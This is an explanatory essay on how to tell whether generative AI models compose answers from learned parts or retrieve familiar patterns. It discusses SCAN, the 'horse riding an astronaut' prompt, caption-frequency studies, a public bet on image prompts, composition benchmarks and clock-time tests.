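# Using requests absent from training data to tell composition apart from retrieval

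## What it means to compose an answer or to retrieve one

People often ask models that generate text or pictures for things that do not appear in their training data. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, use the example of a peacock eating rice. Suppose a model's training data include many pictures of peacocks and many of rice, but none of a peacock eating rice. The model could still compose the scene by combining the look of a peacock, learned from pictures of peacocks, with the way a beak picks up rice, learned from pictures of chickens. Or it could retrieve the closest whole scene it has learned, such as a chicken eating rice or a peacock fanning its tail with no rice in the picture.

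Composition means building an answer from separately learned parts and a way of joining them, so that new combinations of known parts work. A part can be an object, an attribute, a relation, a fact or a rule. Retrieval means producing an answer that follows whole patterns seen in training, whether copied or lightly adapted. Retrieval in this sense needs no database, since the patterns can be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A request is absent when its parts occur in the training data but their combination is missing or very rare there. A probe is an absent request that a researcher uses to test a model. The default is the common version of a thing or task, such as a clock at ten past ten or arithmetic in base 10. A model returns to the default when it gives that version instead of the one requested or shown.

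Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the condition for a proper test of composition. Every part in the test and every rule for joining parts must have occurred in training, but none of the tested combinations may have. In set notation, P(test) ⊆ P(train), R(test) ⊆ R(train) and C(train) ∩ C(test) = ∅, where P is the set of parts, R the set of rules and C the set of combinations.

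Kong and colleagues point out that fitting the training data does not determine how a model will handle such a request. The data fix its behaviour for peacocks without rice, rice without peacocks, and scenes with neither, but a model that matches all of these perfectly might still draw anything for a peacock with rice. The paper proves that the missing pair is determined if the scene can be broken into low-level pieces and the inputs to each piece have already occurred in some training example, possibly a different one for each piece. Here, the chicken examples cover the beak with the rice, and the peacock examples cover the tail.

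### How the models learn

A text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description, learns from pictures paired with captions. In the usual design, called a diffusion model, a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to each picture, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Developers commonly build one by attaching a picture encoder to a language model and training the two on pictures paired with questions and answers. The encoder often comes from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures with their captions.

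A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Developers then train it further with example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers that are correct. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### Mixing and matching

Between composition and retrieval, a model can also join fragments of patterns it has seen, and these fragments need not match the parts a person would name. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out a case of this in full mathematical detail. They began by asking how diffusion models make new pictures, when a model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training pictures. As such a model removes noise, the half-formed picture moves towards the training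 picture it most resembles, and the pull strengthens as the resemblance grows, until the two are identical. Real diffusion models must therefore be missing the objective in some useful way.

Kamb and Ganguli traced the miss to two limits of the small convolutional networks they studied. Each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it, and the network applies the same operation everywhere in the picture. Under those limits, each patch moves toward its own nearest training patch, which produces a mosaic of patches from many different pictures. Formulas built on this idea, without using a trained network, predicted the individual outputs of real networks with a median r² (the share of variation accounted for) of about 0.95 on four standard sets of small images. The formulas also explain the well-known extra limbs, because neighbouring patches can fit together without anything limiting the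 total number of arms.

For networks with attention, which lets distant regions of a picture influence each other, the fit dropped to about 0.77. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) also reports that networks with only local vision sometimes copied training images, so locality cannot be the whole source of novelty. Still, the mosaic is a useful example of how a picture can be new as a whole even though every patch comes from the training images, which makes novelty in the output weak evidence of composition.

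### The phrase book and the SCAN test

The dispute predates today's models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against the idea that networks of simple linked units, the ancestors of today's systems, could explain how the mind works. Their argument rests on systematicity, which means that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers must represent sentences as structures built from reusable parts, each of which contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. A network can behave systematically,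 but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge is about explanation, and good test scores do not answer it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly but does not explain why all four entries should be there. Conversely, a machine can compute over symbols such as John, loves and Mary and still not be systematic, which is Kenneth Aizawa's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations. They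 complain that most benchmarks measure behaviour, while the people who make them draw conclusions about representations.

The SCAN benchmark, introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), turned the old argument into an experiment. It consists of 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard language architecture of the time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". When tested on commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right.

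The networks' gradual recovery from this collapse is perhaps more telling. With eight combined "jump" commands added to the training data, accuracy on the others reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A learner with a rule for "twice" would not have needed these extra examples. In a parallel test with "turn left", networks scored about 90%, but one of them could execute "jump right and turn left twice" and not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni call what the networks did well "mix-and-match".

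Later results on SCAN depend heavily on the procedure used. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on the split of SCAN that demands longer action sequences than any in training. The model scored 99.7% when it first broke each command into shorter ones and then solved those in order, but 16.2% when it was given the same worked translations and did not break the commands up first. The high score is partly due to the prompt, which demonstrated how to break up a command and was meant to cover the meaning of every word. Without that help, the split remains hard for models of moderate size. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two models with seven and eight billion parameters on the shorter commands and got 18.4% and 11.9%, and reinforcement learning raised the better results only to about 23%.

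### What each view predicts

If a model composes, its success on a combination should follow from its success on the parts. Suppose it draws a recognisable peacock nine times in ten and a recognisable bird eating rice eight times in ten. If the two succeed independently and the model never fails to join them, it should draw a peacock eating rice with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dropping the independence assumption would change this estimate little, because with those two rates the chance of getting both parts right must lie between 0.70 and 0.80. The assumption about joining matters much more, since a model that joins the parts correctly half the time would succeed with probability 0.36.

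If a model retrieves its answers, it should succeed more often when the parts of a request occur together more often in the training data, however well it handles each part alone. A common measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information, log[p(a,b) / p(a)p(b)], which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between pointwise mutual information and the accuracy of CLIP and of models built on it. When a model that retrieves makes errors, they should return to the default. Fu and Liu looked for such a drift by counting how often each three-token sequence in the wrong answers appeared in the training outputs. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave wrong answers made of more common sequences than models trained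 with reinforcement learning did.

A low score on a pair therefore means little unless the model's success rate on each part is also measured. A model that succeeds on one part 60% of the time and on the other 50% of the time will get only 30% of the pairs right, even if it composes perfectly.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), by researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and elsewhere, used the product of the two single-skill accuracies as the reference for pairs of digit tasks. The researchers taught language models small skills, each stored as a block of learned input vectors while the model itself stayed fixed. One skill shifts digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When asked for two skills in a single call, the models averaged at most 7.6% accuracy. When they wrote out the first result and applied the second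 skill in a separate call, they averaged 88.2% to 100%, a gap too large to be explained by weakness in the individual skills.

Retrieval does not obviously explain it either, because most of the wrong digit strings matched neither skill applied alone. A model can fall far below the product because it fails to combine the skills, without falling back on any default. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. The decisions within a compound task arise in contexts that practice on single parts never covers, so even perfect accuracy on the parts does not guarantee any accuracy on the whole. Another test by the INSAIT group does seem to show a model depending on whole pairs. On one model, skills reached a median of 98.0% with the partner blocks they were trained next to, but 12.7% with substitute blocks for the same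 operations, even though each substitute was at least 90% accurate alone.

### Four meanings of "absent"

When writers call a request new, unseen or out of distribution, they don't always say which of four things is missing from the training data.

- **The exact wording.** Most sentences occur only once even in a large corpus, so this sort of absence is the normal condition of language use and success under it shows little. When Lake and Baroni cut SCAN's training share to 2%, every test command without an "and" or "after" still turned up somewhere in training, eight times on average.
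- **The combination.** This is absence in the sense defined above, and it comes in degrees. Vegner and colleagues revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles familiar words in new company, provided each keeps a position it has held before. A strongly systematic one handles a word in a position it has never held. A horse riding an astronaut is close to the strong end, since pictures hardly ever make the horse the rider.
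- **A part.** Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained in 2023 on invented languages, with rules such as "repeat this three times". The training rules produced between two and eight symbols. The network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once.
- **The whole kind of task.** The same puzzles, in which a solver must infer the meaning of nonsense words from a few examples, were presumably unfamiliar to GPT-4, which got 58% of them right. Here a failure could come from almost anywhere.

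The line between composing and retrieving depends on how finely a request is divided into parts. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) notes that SCAN's length split contains no training command of the form "walk around left thrice", while about 80% of its test commands include one. That form could count as a missing part or as a missing combination of "around left" and "thrice". Lake and Baroni treated the split as a fair test of known elements, but a network that treats such phrases as single units would be facing one it had never seen. Arithmetic in base 9 raises the same difficulty, because carrying could count as one rule for all bases or as a habit tied to the number ten.

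### Other explanations of a failure

A model may fail a probe because it is weak on one of the parts, which the product rule is meant to detect. It may also have both parts and the means to join them, but still produce the common version because that version is much more probable. That answer is retrieved, but it does not prove that the model can't compose, and a more emphatic request might get it to do so. The model may also have misread the request as a slip. People who write "a horse riding an astronaut" have usually made one, so a system that quietly corrects slips will serve most of them well.

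A model asked to do two things may also do only one. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) often found this error when the prompt gave examples of two simple tasks and then asked for both together. The models performed one task alone more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. Examples in the prompt, like training, can therefore pull a model towards a familiar pattern.

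A model can also fail because the output itself is hard to produce. Drawing a scene takes more than understanding its description, and writing text can cause problems too. On SCAN's length split, Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8%, but it scored 60.2% when they stopped it from ending its answer too early. Vegner and colleagues cite a similar case in COGS, a test that asks for the logical form of a sentence. When its revisers changed how the answers were written but not what they meant, the same models did much better. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) studies audio-language models, which take sound and text. It attributes their failures to different stages in different models, from picking the right stretch of sound to formatting the reply, and recommends measuring each stage separately.

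Models can fail at combined tasks for reasons other than formatting. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined tasks that models had solved separately in all three attempts, and accuracy fell on all but two of the datasets. Neither overlong prompts nor unreadable answers accounted for the drop.

### Other explanations of a success

A model may answer correctly only because its training data contains the test item or a close copy, a problem called contamination. The data may, for example, already include a peacock eating rice, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can check. Contamination becomes more likely once a test is well known. Vegner and colleagues think researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models whose training data they control.

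The model may instead have taken a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the step being tested. Psychologists found this problem in a task where an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. The task seems to require understanding "same" and "different", but some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display.

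Shortcuts in language models can be hard to detect even by examining the models' internal layers. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) decoded the intermediate layers of a small Llama model as it correctly solved two-step problems. When asked for the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the model typically showed the English opposite, "authentic", in these layers before it produced "auténtico". When asked for the birth year of a film's director, it usually gave the year with no detectable trace of the director. Across tasks, the presence of such a trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

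## A horse riding an astronaut

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, and a picture of an astronaut riding a horse became its emblem. Few people had seen such a scene, so the picture looked like good evidence that the model could compose. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) soon reported limits in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They wrote fourteen deliberately hard prompts and got ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one image that met the whole request, and none produced ten.

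In May Google announced its own model, Imagen, and claimed it had a "deep level of language understanding". In *Horse rides astronaut*, the psychologist Gary Marcus responded by reversing the famous prompt. Imagen drew astronauts on horses very well, but in all four examples he reproduced, it failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Other researchers suggested reasons. One joked that Imagen had the wrong training set, another thought it had enough common sense to reject the idea, and a third wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things occur in the world. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got correct pictures from Imagen by rewording the prompt slightly to ask for a horse riding "on shoulders of" an astronaut.

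Marcus concluded from this that Imagen must have failed to understand the sentence, since it could draw the scene. Its success with the usual order might then come from something like keyword matching, with the figures arranged by default. He was right that Imagen could draw the scene. But he also took the reworded prompt to refute the idea that a strong expectation about who rides whom had caused the failure. It doesn't refute this, because a model strongly biased towards the common picture could fail on the short prompt and still succeed on a more explicit one. The word "shoulders" also evokes a familiar pattern, a child on a parent's shoulders, which a model that retrieves could adapt. Marcus had no access to Imagen and conceded that his analysis relied on examples other people had published.

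Later models had the same difficulty. When Marcus repeated the test with DALL-E 3, he added a bowl of cherries to avoid reusing a widely discussed prompt. None of the pictures showed a horse riding an astronaut. Google's Gemini produced the scene only after several rounds of correction, and then in one picture out of three.

### Counting triples in the training captions

Outsiders can test whether training frequencies explain such failures only if they can count what is in the training data. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They parsed about 1.37 billion captions to extract triples of subject, verb and object, such as (dog, chase, ball). From these they built a set of about 769 triples that a person could in principle draw,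 with each pair of things in both orders. The model drew one picture per triple. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

They then fitted a regression, which estimates how the rating changes with each of several counts while the others stay fixed:

alignment = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(SVO + 1) + b₂ log₁₀(OVS + 1) + role terms

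Alignment is the rating, SVO is the count of the requested triple, and OVS is the count of its reverse. The role terms measure how often each word occurs in its requested role in other triples, and how often the subject and object occur in the opposite role. Because the counts are on a logarithmic scale, each coefficient is roughly the change in alignment when a count increases tenfold.

| Prompts | Effect of the triple's own count | Effect of the reverse's count |
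|---|---|---|
| Reverse never seen | +0.31 | none to measure |
| Requested order never seen | none to measure | −0.06 (p = 0.38) |
| Both seen, commoner order requested | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both seen, rarer order requested | +0.14 | −0.11 (p = 0.11) |

The gain of 0.31 is nearly a third of the scale. Of the 26 prompts in that group whose triples occurred more than 100 times, 18 had an average rating above 0.75, the paper's threshold for success. The failures also differed with frequency. Pictures for very rare triples tended to leave out the subject or the object, while failed pictures for frequent triples often showed both in a more common relation.

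If no caption in LAION has a horse riding an astronaut, that prompt belongs with the triples whose requested order the model had never seen. For these triples, how often the reverse order appeared in captions made no significant difference, but the picture was worse the more often the requested subject appeared elsewhere as an object (−0.19). On this account, a ball chasing a dog comes out badly because balls are usually the things being chased, rather than because many captions have dogs chasing balls. Such a model resembles Hadley's weakly systematic learner.

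The paper's abstract suggests instead that frequent captions about astronauts riding horses tend to worsen pictures of a horse riding an astronaut. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge in the body that they found no strong evidence for this. The only significant penalty associated with the frequency of the reverse arrangement (−0.40) appeared when the prompt requested the more common order, so more captions of the rarer arrangement went with worse pictures of the more common one. The researchers still conclude that the model mixes and matches, since the counts of whole triples and of words in particular roles both affected the ratings. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but a weaker claim than the one about horses and astronauts.

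The parser also makes it uncertain which triples are unseen. It found triples in only about 10% of captions. Many captions are fragments without a verb, so "astronaut on a horse" would not be counted even if the picture beside it showed the relation. Lovering and Pavlick read samples by hand and found that 36 of 100 parsed captions should not have yielded a triple and that 5 of 100 unparsed ones should have. The unparsed captions outnumber the parsed ones by about nine to one. Scaled up, these samples imply some 62 million missed triples against about 48 million correct ones. A closer search for four of the unseen triples found no examples, which is reassuring, but four is a very small sample. Noise in a count also tends to shrink its estimated effect, so bad measurement may explain part of the null result.

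### Whether the familiar version gets in the way

*Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) argues that a common reverse does make a request harder to draw correctly. Models asked for a mouse chasing a cat drew a cat chasing a mouse, yet the same models could draw a mouse chasing a boy. Chasing is an unusual role for the mouse in both requests, so it can't explain the difference, but the many pictures of cats chasing mice could.

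Malakouti and Kovashka's benchmark, RoleBench, covers ten relations, including riding, in a common and a rare direction. A vision-language model scored each picture against both the requested sentence and its reverse. DALL-E 3's pictures for the rare direction averaged 68.9 on the requested sentence and 84.9 on the reverse, and the other four models' pictures also scored higher on the reverse. The models thus tended to return to the default, the common direction. This does not settle the disagreement with Lovering and Pavlick, because Malakouti and Kovashka did not count examples in the training data, and the grader may share the bias of the models it grades.

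They also trained SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on in-between scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The reverse's lead over the requested sentence shrank from 23.1 points to 7.9, almost entirely because the reverse's score fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the requested sentence rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. Human judges preferred the retrained model's pictures to SDXL's in 69% of comparisons, but the training seems to have weakened the default much more than it taught the model to draw the new scene.

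Human judgments of DALL-E 3's pictures showed a similar bias. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 30 prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", swapped the two nouns, and had participants pick out the pictures that matched. Agreement between pictures and prompts fell significantly after the swap. It dropped a lot for "on", "in" and "chasing" but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", which mean the same in either order, so changing the word order is not enough to cause the drop. The role of frequency is less clear, because a language model's estimates of how likely each prompt was had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings.

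### A bet on five prompts

Meanwhile a wager had turned the question into a public contest. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would handle this kind of request by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
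- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

A model would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was correct in every detail. DALL-E 2 didn't get any of the prompts fully right. It often drew everything in the prompt but combined the parts in the most likely way, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut.

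The bet's terms were generous, because a model passed a prompt if at least one of its ten pictures was right. If a model gets a fraction p of its pictures right, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about one half when p is 7%. Winning the bet could therefore show that a model sometimes draws the right scene, but not that it does so reliably.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen of Surge, a data-labelling company, had his professional raters judge the pictures, and they passed only the cat. Marcus replied in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that current systems were still very weak at working out a sentence's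 meaning from its parts. Alexander withdrew his claim.

Alexander reports the later results in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In January 2024 Surge's team credited DALL-E 3 with two of the five. In December 2024 Alexander judged that Imagen 3 had got three, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, got all five right, each on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted the win, counting a slightly off-colour basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

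Five first-try successes are much stronger evidence than the bet required. A model that succeeded half the time on each prompt would get all five right only one time in 32. Alexander saw the result as support for his view that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns. He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite produce a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once.

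### Marcus's reply and Davis's reruns

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on data made to resemble them. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed on. In one, he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel.

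These failures are poor evidence of retrieval, because a model that drew each character correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only a third of the time, and would fail four times running in about one session out of five. Only the second arm is a full return to the default. A two-headed bear isn't a familiar image, so the model had moved away from the ordinary bear without producing the requested one. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised the bet's prompts. He predicts that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

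The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. In July 2025 he gave GPT-4o 17 prompts that he had tried on ChatGPT the previous November, plus one new one. Most asked for a familiar thing with an unusual part, such as a rabbit with human ears. GPT-4o had three chances at each prompt, and Davis described what was wrong after each incorrect picture. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in November. In July GPT-4o failed on only four of those and on the new prompt, which asked for a bicycle with both pedals showing.

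The three-tries rule measures whether a user can steer a model to the right picture, which is easier than the model getting it right unaided. Even so, at least ten of the 17 were right on the first attempt, including a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, which had each failed three times in November. Some pictures still included the usual parts. An aeroplane with eagle's wings kept its ordinary wings as well, and the first attempt at a bicycle with no wheels had a front wheel. Other failures had less to do with combining parts than with how things work, such as whether coffee would stay in a cup full of holes.

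### Current scores on composition benchmarks

A handful of prompts is too few to measure a success rate, so researchers use benchmarks. For years the standard one was GenEval, which has 553 short prompts for pictures of a few objects with given colours, counts or positions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures generated from these prompts and found that the best model satisfied 96.7% of the prompts. GenEval's automatic grader was no longer accurate for newer models, and it scored one model 17.7 points lower than the human judges did. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Of 227 pictures that GenEval's grader rejected, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct.

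The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). A typical long prompt describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. By human judgement, the best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

The product rule accounts for most of that gap, which could otherwise be mistaken for a failure to combine. If each atom succeeded independently 85.3% of the time, every atom would be right in about 38% of prompts, averaged over prompts of three to ten atoms. This doesn't show that the models combined objects well, because relations also count as atoms and are among the weakest. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. On the longest prompts, the four strongest models averaged close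 to zero, while the same calculation predicts about 13%.

Errors on long requests may not be independent. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that counting, negation and position interfere with one another. In their illustration, three skills that each work 70% of the time succeed together about 20% of the time, compared with 34% if they were independent. They add that larger models alone won't close the gap.

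Models have improved a good deal since those tests. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 a score of 8.96 out of 10 for following prompts, against 5.48 for GPT Image 1. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests what still fails, using 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One of its nine groups of prompts asks for scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. The strict score below is the percentage of prompts on which a picture met every hard requirement.

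| Model | Scenes against common sense | All nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 38.4 | 40.5 |

The image models do better on scenes that contradict common sense than on the benchmark as a whole. The two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but improbable scenes no longer seem especially hard for the models to produce.

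The rewritten prompts bear on Marcus's 2022 argument that the weakness lay between the language and the picture. The same image model scored ten points higher on scenes that defy common sense when a language model first spelled out the scene. Much of the overall gain came from prompts with an implicit calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, which the language model could work out. On prompts about space and perspective, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so a clearer description doesn't help with every kind of prompt. GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the scene, which lets it set each object's position explicitly, though its pictures are less attractive.

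### Success on a famous prompt

Image models can now draw a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. But it is still unclear how reliably the models of late 2026 reverse a relation, because one picture can't establish a success rate and RoleBench's published results include no model newer than Stable Diffusion 3.5.

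The prompt is also no longer absent from training data. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) includes it among its stock examples, along with a shark in the desert, and four years of discussion have put pictures of the scene on the web. Developers can also train on this whole type of request. For *UniEvo-VL* (2026), researchers wrote 50,000 training prompts to go with GenEval 2 and kept the official 800 for testing. In a web summary of Lovering and Pavlick's paper, Lovering notes that reinforcement learning with direct feedback on this sort of problem has apparently helped, but expects the underlying weakness to persist in less obvious forms.

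But publicity alone did not fix the problem. In June 2025, three years after the prompt became famous, none of the four Imagen 4 pictures Marcus reported in *Image generation* was correct. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples, but when he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, the tree grew out of the monkey. Results on Davis's prompts also improved, though his four-eared rabbit was never nearly as well known as the horse.

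The later successes make it hard to defend the claim, made by some of Alexander's commenters in 2022, that image models need an entirely new design before they can draw such scenes. But a model that draws a horse riding an astronaut may have learned a relation of riding that applies to any rider, or it may have learned only this rider and this mount. Testing it on new reversals of ordinary relations could show which it has learned, provided the tester also measures how often it draws the common order correctly.

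## Clocks that always show ten past ten and the full wine glass

To draw a horse riding an astronaut, a model has to put two things into an unusual relation. Other requests absent from training data involve a single object in a state that photographs rarely show, such as a wine glass filled to the brim or a clock at 2:35. These are difficult because the model has to depart from a very strong default. Photographed wine glasses are usually half full, and watches in advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, a setting that psychological experiments link to warmer feelings about the product.

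Clocks make a good probe because the angles of the two hands determine whether a picture is right. Errors are also easy to sort, since a wrong clock may default to 10:10, have its hands swapped, or show some other time.

It is less clear what the training data lacks for such a request. The web surely contains photographs of clocks at 2:35, but few captions are likely to mention the time. A model could therefore be trained on many images of the hands in that position without learning which words describe it. It would then lack one of the parts it needs, the link between a written time and the angles of the two hands, so a failure would be weak evidence about whether it can combine parts it has.

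### Three clocks and four ways of asking

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 text-to-image models on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers models from many developers. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or old-fashioned alarm clocks. The target times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and their order changed between rounds. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time varied:

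- **No time.** The prompt left the hands free.
- **Digits.** The prompt listed the three times from left to right.
- **Words.** The prompt described where each hand points. For 2:35, the hour hand was to be seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, with the minute hand at the 7.
- **Words and a reference dial.** The prompt added a plain diagram of the three dials, drawn by a script, and told the model to use it only for the hand angles.

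Two AI models read every dial without knowing which model had drawn it, what the prompt was or which times were correct. A third AI model settled most disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the remaining 20 of the 5,385 dials. A dial counted as right if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour.

When the prompt gave no time, 67% of the pictures from the 52 models showed all three clocks at 10:10. Cazzaniga then tried all four requests on the 20 current models, though two could not accept a reference dial.

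| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and a reference dial | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Writing the time down weakened the 10:10 default, but two thirds of the pictures still had at least one wrong clock. With digits, 309 of the 540 dials were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Most of the others showed some unrelated time, and 26 had the hour and minute hands swapped but otherwise in the right positions.

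Describing the hands' positions in words worked no better than giving the time in digits (a difference of −4 percentage points, 95% interval −10 to +1). If the only obstacle were converting "2:35" into hand positions, a prompt that gave those positions should have helped. The minute hand's instruction was as simple as pointing at a numeral, though the hour hand's "seven twelfths of the way" may be a hard phrase in itself.

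Showing the models a reference dial raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 points compared with giving the time in digits (interval 28 to 45). Most of these models can evidently draw hands at 2:35, so the weakness lies somewhere in turning the text into a drawing. But the dial also shows where the hands go, and copying that layout into a new style is easier than working it out from a sentence.

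### Which models failed, and how

Few of the models scored near the 34% average. With digits, eight of the 20 got at least five of their nine pictures fully right, and eleven got none. That split also explains why all three dials in a picture were right so often. Single dials were right 43% of the time, and if every dial had that chance independently, all three would be right in only about 8% of pictures.

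| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time given (of 27) | Right with digits (of 9) | Right with words (of 9) | Right with reference (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
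| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time from text alone. With only text, Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to the default 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a time in words. They moved the hands only when they also had the diagram.

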